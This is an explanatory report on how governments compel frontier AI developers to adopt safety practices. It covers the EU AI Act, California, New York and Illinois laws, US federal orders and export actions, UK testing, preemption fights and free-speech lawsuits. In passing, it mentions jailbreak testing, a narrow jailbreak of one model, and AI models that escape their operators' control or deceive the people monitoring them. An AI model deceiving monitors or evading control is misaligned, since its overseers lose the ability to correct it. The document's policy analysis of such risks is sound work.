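# How governments compel frontier AI developers to adopt safety practices

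## What governments ask of AI developers and how they can insist

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, official orders and agreements that governments use to try to get developers of the most capable AI models to guard against severe harm. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. The European Union has a statute backed by fines and the power to take a model off the market. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, while the federal government has relied mostly on agreements with the companies and, in June 2026, on an export order. The United Kingdom has a government institute that tests models, but no statute requires developers to hand them over.

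### The companies and the practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The group changes over time because each strong new model raises the standard the others must meet.

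Legislators mainly fear that someone may use a model to do great damage, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers, or that a model may escape its operators' control. California's statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for such harm at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that does upwards of $1 billion of damage.

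To reduce risks of that order, governments ask for these safety practices:

- Risk assessment: the developer works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, how likely that is, and what would lower the odds.
- Tests for dangerous abilities: testers set the model tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in software or planning a chemical synthesis, and record how far it gets. They also try to trick it past its safeguards, which practitioners call jailbreaking.
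- A safety framework: this is the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. A developer might promise, for example, to keep back any model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place.
- Security of model weights: the weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the files that hold them are in effect the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot call the copy back.
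- Incident reports: the developer tells a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong, such as a theft of weights that leads to injuries, or a model that deceives the people monitoring it.
- Outside testing: a government body or an independent company examines the model. Before the launch of its Fable 5 model, by the account in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private organisations joined the company's own staff in attacking the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total.
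- Holding back an unsafe model: the developer delays a release, limits it to vetted customers, or withdraws a model already in use. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a small group of critical infrastructure companies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes.

California's law extends some of these practices to a developer's use of its own model inside the company. A model can escape oversight or be stolen months before the public hears of it.

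Most of these practices were familiar to the companies before any law required them. When California's legislature passed its statute in September 2025, it found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The dispute is mostly over who decides how much testing is enough and what happens to a company that skips it.

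### Why compel the companies, and why not

A company that releases a model collects the revenue, but if a criminal uses the model to shut down a water utility, the people without water bear most of the loss. Economists call such a loss an externality, and the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* rests its case for guardrails on it, as summarized on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank. A developer weighing another month of tests will count all of its own lost sales, but will count harm to strangers only to the extent that lawsuits or bad publicity would make the company bear it. Lawsuits only partly correct this imbalance, because they come after the harm and the damages from a large enough disaster can exceed what the company could ever pay.

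Competition makes developers less willing to delay a launch for safety testing. If one developer spends an extra month on tests, its rivals launch first and take the customers. They might all prefer that everyone test for the extra month, but none can do so alone without risking that loss. The French organisation CeSIA argues that competitive pressure may compromise safety even at well-meaning companies, and that a private firm may lack the legitimacy to make decisions that affect whole populations. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of testing for longer, but only where the rule applies. A Californian or EU law does little about a rival that sells elsewhere.

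The developer runs the tests, keeps the logs and knows about the near misses, so outsiders who want to judge whether a model is safe have to take the developer's word or find a way to examine the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". California's legislators gave much the same reason for requiring reports.

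Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed to three further features of the technology: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and it is hard to stop an ability from spreading once one model has it. All three favour acting before release, when only the developer has the model. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that self-regulation such as voluntary certification could help, but thought it would probably be insufficient without government intervention.

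Critics of compulsion reply that the knowledge to write good rules does not exist yet. Methods for testing models change from year to year, and a statute that prescribes today's tests will keep companies running them after better ones have appeared. A vague statute leaves companies guessing what they must do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum by Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, who complained when she signed the first version of her state's law in December 2025 that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". California tried to avoid both problems by letting each large developer write its own framework and review it every year, and by telling a state department to recommend new definitions annually. But this approach lets each company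 decide for itself how strict its framework is.

A second objection is that safety requirements delay AI's benefits. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The harm from delay is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders want the same ability. The companies with early access to Mythos reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. Each week without such a model leaves those vulnerabilities open, but it also keeps the tool from attackers, which is why Anthropic chose its first users so carefully.

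Other critics worry less about the rules themselves than about how the regulator might abuse them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers voluntary testing by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to which Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models before release since 2024. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, also fears abuse, but it asks Congress for a statute that provides for disclosure and judicial review. It imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

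Officials can also get it wrong. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood the reason to be a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but in the same statement it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

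These objections are stronger against some rules than others. A duty to report serious accidents does not lock developers into a particular testing method, and it gives officials little power to abuse. Both objections can be raised against a power to decide which models may be sold.

### From a promise to a ban

The weakest instrument is a voluntary commitment, which a company can break without legal penalty unless some other law applies. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced a set of these commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records the companies' promises to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Governments can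 arrange such commitments within weeks and without legislation.

Governments can legally require developers to publish their safety practices while leaving the substance largely to the company. California's bill is the clearest example, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as "very light-touch" and centred on transparency. A large developer must publish its safety framework on its website and follow it. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk, but a developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, can face a civil penalty. The weakness is that a developer can limit its obligations by promising little.

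A duty to act requires a developer to achieve a result or at least make a serious effort. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act uses this term for general-purpose models capable enough to carry the strictest duties. It gives little detail on how to meet the requirement, so independent experts drew up a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A developer may decline to sign the code, but it must still meet the duty in the Act, and the Commission's guidelines warn that it can expect more questions about how it does so.

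Under an approval system, a company cannot release a model until the government permits it, whereas under a duty to act, the company can release the model and the regulator then has to find a breach. No statute in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom requires government approval before a frontier model is released. Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress.

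In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration nonetheless came close to licensing frontier models. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and let the administration screen the users (Ruwitch and Simon, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, 2026). A broad launch followed in July, after the administration reportedly consented. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, and reasons that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The public record doesn't fully establish OpenAI's motives, but the inference is fair given the sequence, because a request carries more force when the official making it has just shut down a competitor's product. Outsiders also cannot check the terms, because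 the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

A ban is the strongest instrument. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI, including the social scoring of individuals. These prohibitions do not restrict the development of powerful models, but the Commission can order a single dangerous model to be withdrawn from the European market.

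### Who can give an order

An order binds a developer if disobeying it brings a penalty, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has the clearest authority to issue such orders. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission imposes the fines itself and does not have to wait for national regulators.

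American federal power is more improvised. CAISI tests by agreement and cannot compel anyone, but the Commerce Department's export office can. It sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring an export licence for access by foreigners, then lifted the controls on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The legal basis is doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that treating Fable's reply to a user as a release of the technology is a considerable stretch, because the user never receives the weights or the source code.

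States mostly enforce their laws through the courts. New York differs by letting its Department of Financial Services make rules and charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration (Davis Polk, 2026). In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), though from 2028 the state will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

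| Jurisdiction | Public body | What it does | Can it give a developer a binding order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office (European Commission) | Supervises general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2026 |
| United States, federal | CAISI | Tests models by agreement | No |
| United States, federal | Treasury, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Run the voluntary framework for early access to models | Not under Executive Order 14409 |
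| United States, federal | Commerce Department's export office | Decides which exports need a licence | Yes, but its power over access to models is in dispute |
| California | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | The Office receives reports; the Attorney General sues | No; a court imposes penalties |
| New York (from January 2027) | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | The Department makes rules and receives reports; the Attorney General seeks penalties | In part; the Department can make binding rules and penalise missing filings |
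| Illinois (from January 2027) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | The Agency receives reports; the Attorney General sues | No; a court imposes penalties |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Tests models by agreement | No |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators, such as those for online safety and data protection | Enforce the laws of their own fields | Yes, within those fields only |

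## How long it has taken to pass binding laws

The European Union took 63 months to go from proposing an AI law to having the power to fine a frontier developer. California took 23 months, counting from an earlier bill that its governor vetoed, and New York will have taken 22 months when its law comes into effect on January 1, 2027. Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a frontier AI law.

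These figures depend on which dates one counts. A law's duties can take effect a year after the legislature passes it, and officials may not be able to punish companies for ignoring those duties until even later. The table shows the time from the first formal step to the day the government can enforce at least part of the measure, rounded to the nearest month.

| Measure | First step | Signed or issued | Enforceable from | Months |
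|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties on models) | Proposal, April 21, 2021 | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2026 | 63 |
| California SB 53 | Predecessor SB 1047, February 7, 2024 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 23 |
| New York RAISE Act | Bill, March 5, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature's vote, May 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 | 6 and 18, from signature |
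| US Executive Order 14110 | No earlier proposal needed | October 30, 2023 | January 2024 | 3; revoked January 20, 2025 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Not passed | – | 6 so far |
| UK frontier AI law | King's Speech, July 17, 2024 | Not passed | – | 29 so far |

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, such as sorting job applicants or marking exams, and had no rules for the general-purpose models that now underlie most AI products. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify" the text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

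The European Parliament wrote duties for such models into its version of the AI Act in June 2023. Parliament and the member states agreed on a final text that December, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

At that point the Commission still had no power over frontier developers. The duties on general-purpose models started on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, more than six years after the Commission proposed the law.

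The EU spent 39 months making the AI Act and another 24 waiting to enforce it. The wait was meant to give the experts drafting the code of practice time to finish it. The Act called for the code by May 2, 2025, but the Commission published it on July 10, which gave developers about three weeks to read it before their duties began.

Counting from 2021 is a little unfair because the Commission was not trying to regulate frontier models then. Counting from Parliament's text of June 2023 gives 38 months, which is still 15 months longer than California took.

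### California, New York and Illinois

State Senator Scott Wiener started in September 2023 with SB 294, which only declared an intention to legislate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. He introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on February 7, 2024, and it passed both chambers in under seven months. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly approved it 48 to 16 on August 28, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024).

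Between those votes, Wiener cut the bill back after talks with the industry. According to a tracker kept by the news site Tech Policy Press, the changes of August 15 removed a proposed state regulator, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and narrowed the Attorney General's ability to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The Senate approved the weaker version by 30 to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

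Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Experts had written a report on frontier AI policy at Newsom's request, published in June 2025, that recommended more transparency. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), three months after Newsom signed it. The wait was longer in New York, Illinois and the EU.

The law California passed a year after the veto of SB 1047, SB 53, was weaker. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which CSIS counts among the bill's most controversial provisions. Neither SB 53 nor the newer bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan include this requirement. Legislators also amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but removed that requirement before the final vote. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while those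 that mirror what the industry already does have become law. This suggests that, after the veto, Wiener had to choose between passing a modest law soon and passing a stricter one much later, if at all.

New York's legislature was faster still. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* dates the introduction of the RAISE Act to March 5, 2025, and both houses had passed it by June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated over it for six months and signed it on December 19, after the legislature's leaders had agreed to pass a second bill with corrections, which New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced that bill on January 6, 2026 and finished voting on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

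The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, with the same thresholds for training compute and revenue, and set a start date of January 1, 2027. The bill will have taken 22 months from introduction to taking effect. The legislature first passed it in about three months, and most of the remaining time went to Governor Hochul's negotiations and the year between the first signature and the start date.

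Illinois modelled its law, SB 315, on the New York and California laws. Both chambers passed it nearly unanimously in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as strong opposition by the Trump administration to such state laws.

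Illinois had a ready template for its law, but this did not make the law take effect sooner. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules and a duty to disclose who owns the company start on January 1, 2027. Large developers do not have to publish safety frameworks or hire auditors until January 1, 2028, 18 months after the law was signed.

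The companies concerned already have to publish frameworks under California's law, so the waits in New York and Illinois matter less. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since a developer will run the same models everywhere. The waits delay only the requirements that the later laws add. New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and Illinois will be the first of the three to require independent audits.

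Similar bills are at an earlier stage in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would also require outside audits. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that the bill was far from final approval.

### The United States federal government

The US government acted faster than any of these legislatures when the president acted alone. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which did not need a vote in Congress. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The reports had to cover the companies' plans, their security and the results of their safety tests.

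President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The order had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

Trump's export order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days. Executive orders suit emergencies because they can end quickly, but a developer deciding whether to build a costly reporting system can't be sure the duty will outlast the president. A statute is harder to undo because Congress has to pass another one to repeal it.

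The most fully drafted effort in Congress so far is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It combined rules for frontier developers with school curricula, research on job losses and a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

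Seven weeks later, the same group of three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said comments from researchers and civil society groups had improved the draft (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The House has not passed it.

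In the Senate, the main negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the proposals they were considering. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI safety before the August recess, and by mid-September the senators had not published a text.

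Hopes for a Senate bill rose and fell within three weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. On September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the November midterm elections "essentially shut". By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

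Other senators tried narrower or more drastic bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed to require a "kill switch" that the companies would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which skips the committees but fails if any senator objects. The Senate blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. In mid-September, senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

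Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that proposal in September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and pause the development of advanced models. By November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

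As a result of the midterms, Democrats will hold the majority in both houses from January 2027, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports. Members of Congress have since proposed stronger legislation than they did in the summer. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

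By December 4 there was a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a new bill from Senator Adam Schiff called the MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. Schiff's bill would also require approval before every release of an advanced model. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version of FRONTIER, so SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

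Congress is unlikely to pass any of them in its few remaining weeks. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic committee chairs can then schedule the hearings and votes that Republican chairs did not. But a bill usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. A bill with one Republican sponsor is far from having that support.

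Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Trump signed it in January 2027, most of its duties would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. This division makes sense because the government needs time to write safety standards and hire evaluators who can apply them, but its order against Anthropic showed that it can already tell a company to stop on very little notice.

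### The United Kingdom

The Labour Party promised before the July 2024 general election to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning, it made a weaker commitment in the King's Speech of July 17, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but its list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

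Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a law would be passed within the next year to make AI companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. By June 2025 ministers had postponed the law until at least the next session of Parliament, in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. As of December 2026, 29 months after the King's Speech, UK AISI still tests models only by voluntary agreement.

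The British government had been much quicker to set up the institute, which ministers could do without an act of Parliament. They announced it in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Britain therefore had experienced testers years before it had any law for them to apply, whereas the EU had to find staff after writing its law.

### Laws and model releases

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, OpenAI's most capable public model was GPT-3, which could write plausible paragraphs but often failed at simple arithmetic. By the time the Commission could fine developers under the Act, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6, whose first release the White House had asked it to limit.

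Recent model releases have been much closer together than the steps of any of these laws. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in use by June 12, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Each company's releases were thus roughly two to five months apart. At that pace, a company would release four to eleven models in the 22 months that New York needed, and four to nine during the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act.

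Not all of those models are large advances, and a legislature does not need a new law for each. California's requirement that developers publish and follow a safety framework covers every later model above its threshold. Slow lawmaking is a bigger problem for the parts of a statute that fix a number or a method. All three states adopted the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's order of October 2023. The threshold will take effect in New York 38 months after Biden signed that order, and Illinois law will first require developers to publish frameworks 50 months after he signed it.

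How quickly a government can correct a compute threshold depends on whom the legislature has authorised to change it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold unless Parliament or the member states object. New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. California was the first state to bring its law into force, but it may be the slowest to update it, because a state department can only recommend new definitions and the legislature has to pass another bill to adopt them.

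## What blocks, delays or weakens the laws

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt state laws, either by replacing them with a federal law or by forbidding states to legislate on a subject. In 2025, House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with almost no federal rules in their place. Attorneys general and legislators of both parties objected, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

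President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it he argued that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also argued that some states force ideological bias into models and that states sometimes regulate business outside their borders.

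A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump directed federal officials to use lawsuits, agency rules and grants instead:

- The Attorney General had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws.
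- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The last instruction is the most direct threat to California's SB 53, which consists largely of reporting and disclosure duties. It is also doubtful that agencies have the power to override state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

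The Justice Department has had more effect in Colorado. The state's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a place at school. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in results by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The National Law Review describes this as the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order.

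Three days later, a court paused the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the pause. On May 14, before any judge had ruled on the law itself, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

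The lawsuit was only one reason for Colorado's retreat. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and five other leading Colorado Democrats, including the attorney general, had similar concerns. They persuaded the legislature in 2025 to delay the law, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The federal government probably sped up a retreat that had already begun. Its equal protection argument is also weak against frontier safety laws, because a duty to report stolen model weights has nothing to do with race or sex.

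### One national rulebook or fifty

A federal statute would threaten the state laws much more than an executive order would. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal government would impose similar duties, and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

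The sponsors mainly argue that developers need a single standard. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state laws are so alike. But more states could follow with different rules, and California's legislators accepted the same reasoning within the state when they barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, according to an analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

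A better argument for a federal law is that states lack the staff and authority to regulate AI developers well. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of Illinois's audits. The developer will choose and pay its auditor, and Illinois officials have no explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits, so auditors may compete to give their clients the least trouble. Under the June draft, a federal agency could have licensed auditors, set minimum standards and written conflict-of-interest rules. Bullock also points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

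Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would have overridden too much state law. It defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, even if it was worded as a rule on sales or use. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on meat sales because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses.

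On this reading, the draft would have overridden a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worried even more that the draft would block stronger laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI becomes more dangerous.

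The sponsors narrowed the override when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers regarding transparency about risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set rules for the companies that use AI.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected to the bill in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He argued that the override would take effect immediately, but the market for federally licensed auditors would take years to build. The override also no longer had a three-year expiry. If Congress passed that version, it could cancel the Illinois audits due in 2028 before any federal audits had begun.

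Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts. On November 19, Trahan proposed instead that states be allowed to keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does, an approach Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption." Developers would then face several standards again, and someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Floor preemption is still the better option for safety until the federal system has proved effective, because a developer that sells nationwide can follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, but a state cannot enforce a law that Congress has overridden.

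### Free-speech lawsuits against disclosure rules

Companies can also attack a disclosure law in court as a violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Whether the law survives depends largely on which test the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests:

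| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The speech is commercial | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
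| *Zauderer* review | The speech is commercial, and the required facts are uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

The main test case is another suit by xAI, now SpaceXAI. On December 29, 2025, it challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the state to meet, and warned that xAI could still win as the case develops.

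The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws.

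SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because a safety framework contains judgments about how likely a disaster is and which safeguards are adequate, while a list of data sources is mostly factual. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks they posed to children, because it made businesses give opinions on harmful content. The court has also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about substances whose dangers scientists dispute. Developers could make a similar argument about catastrophic AI risk, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged "considerable disagreement among experts" about rogue AI.

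A November 2026 ruling on climate disclosures supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A report on catastrophic AI risk is more like a report on financial risk than one on emissions. In California's favour, SB 53 lets each developer describe its approach in its own words and redact trade secrets.

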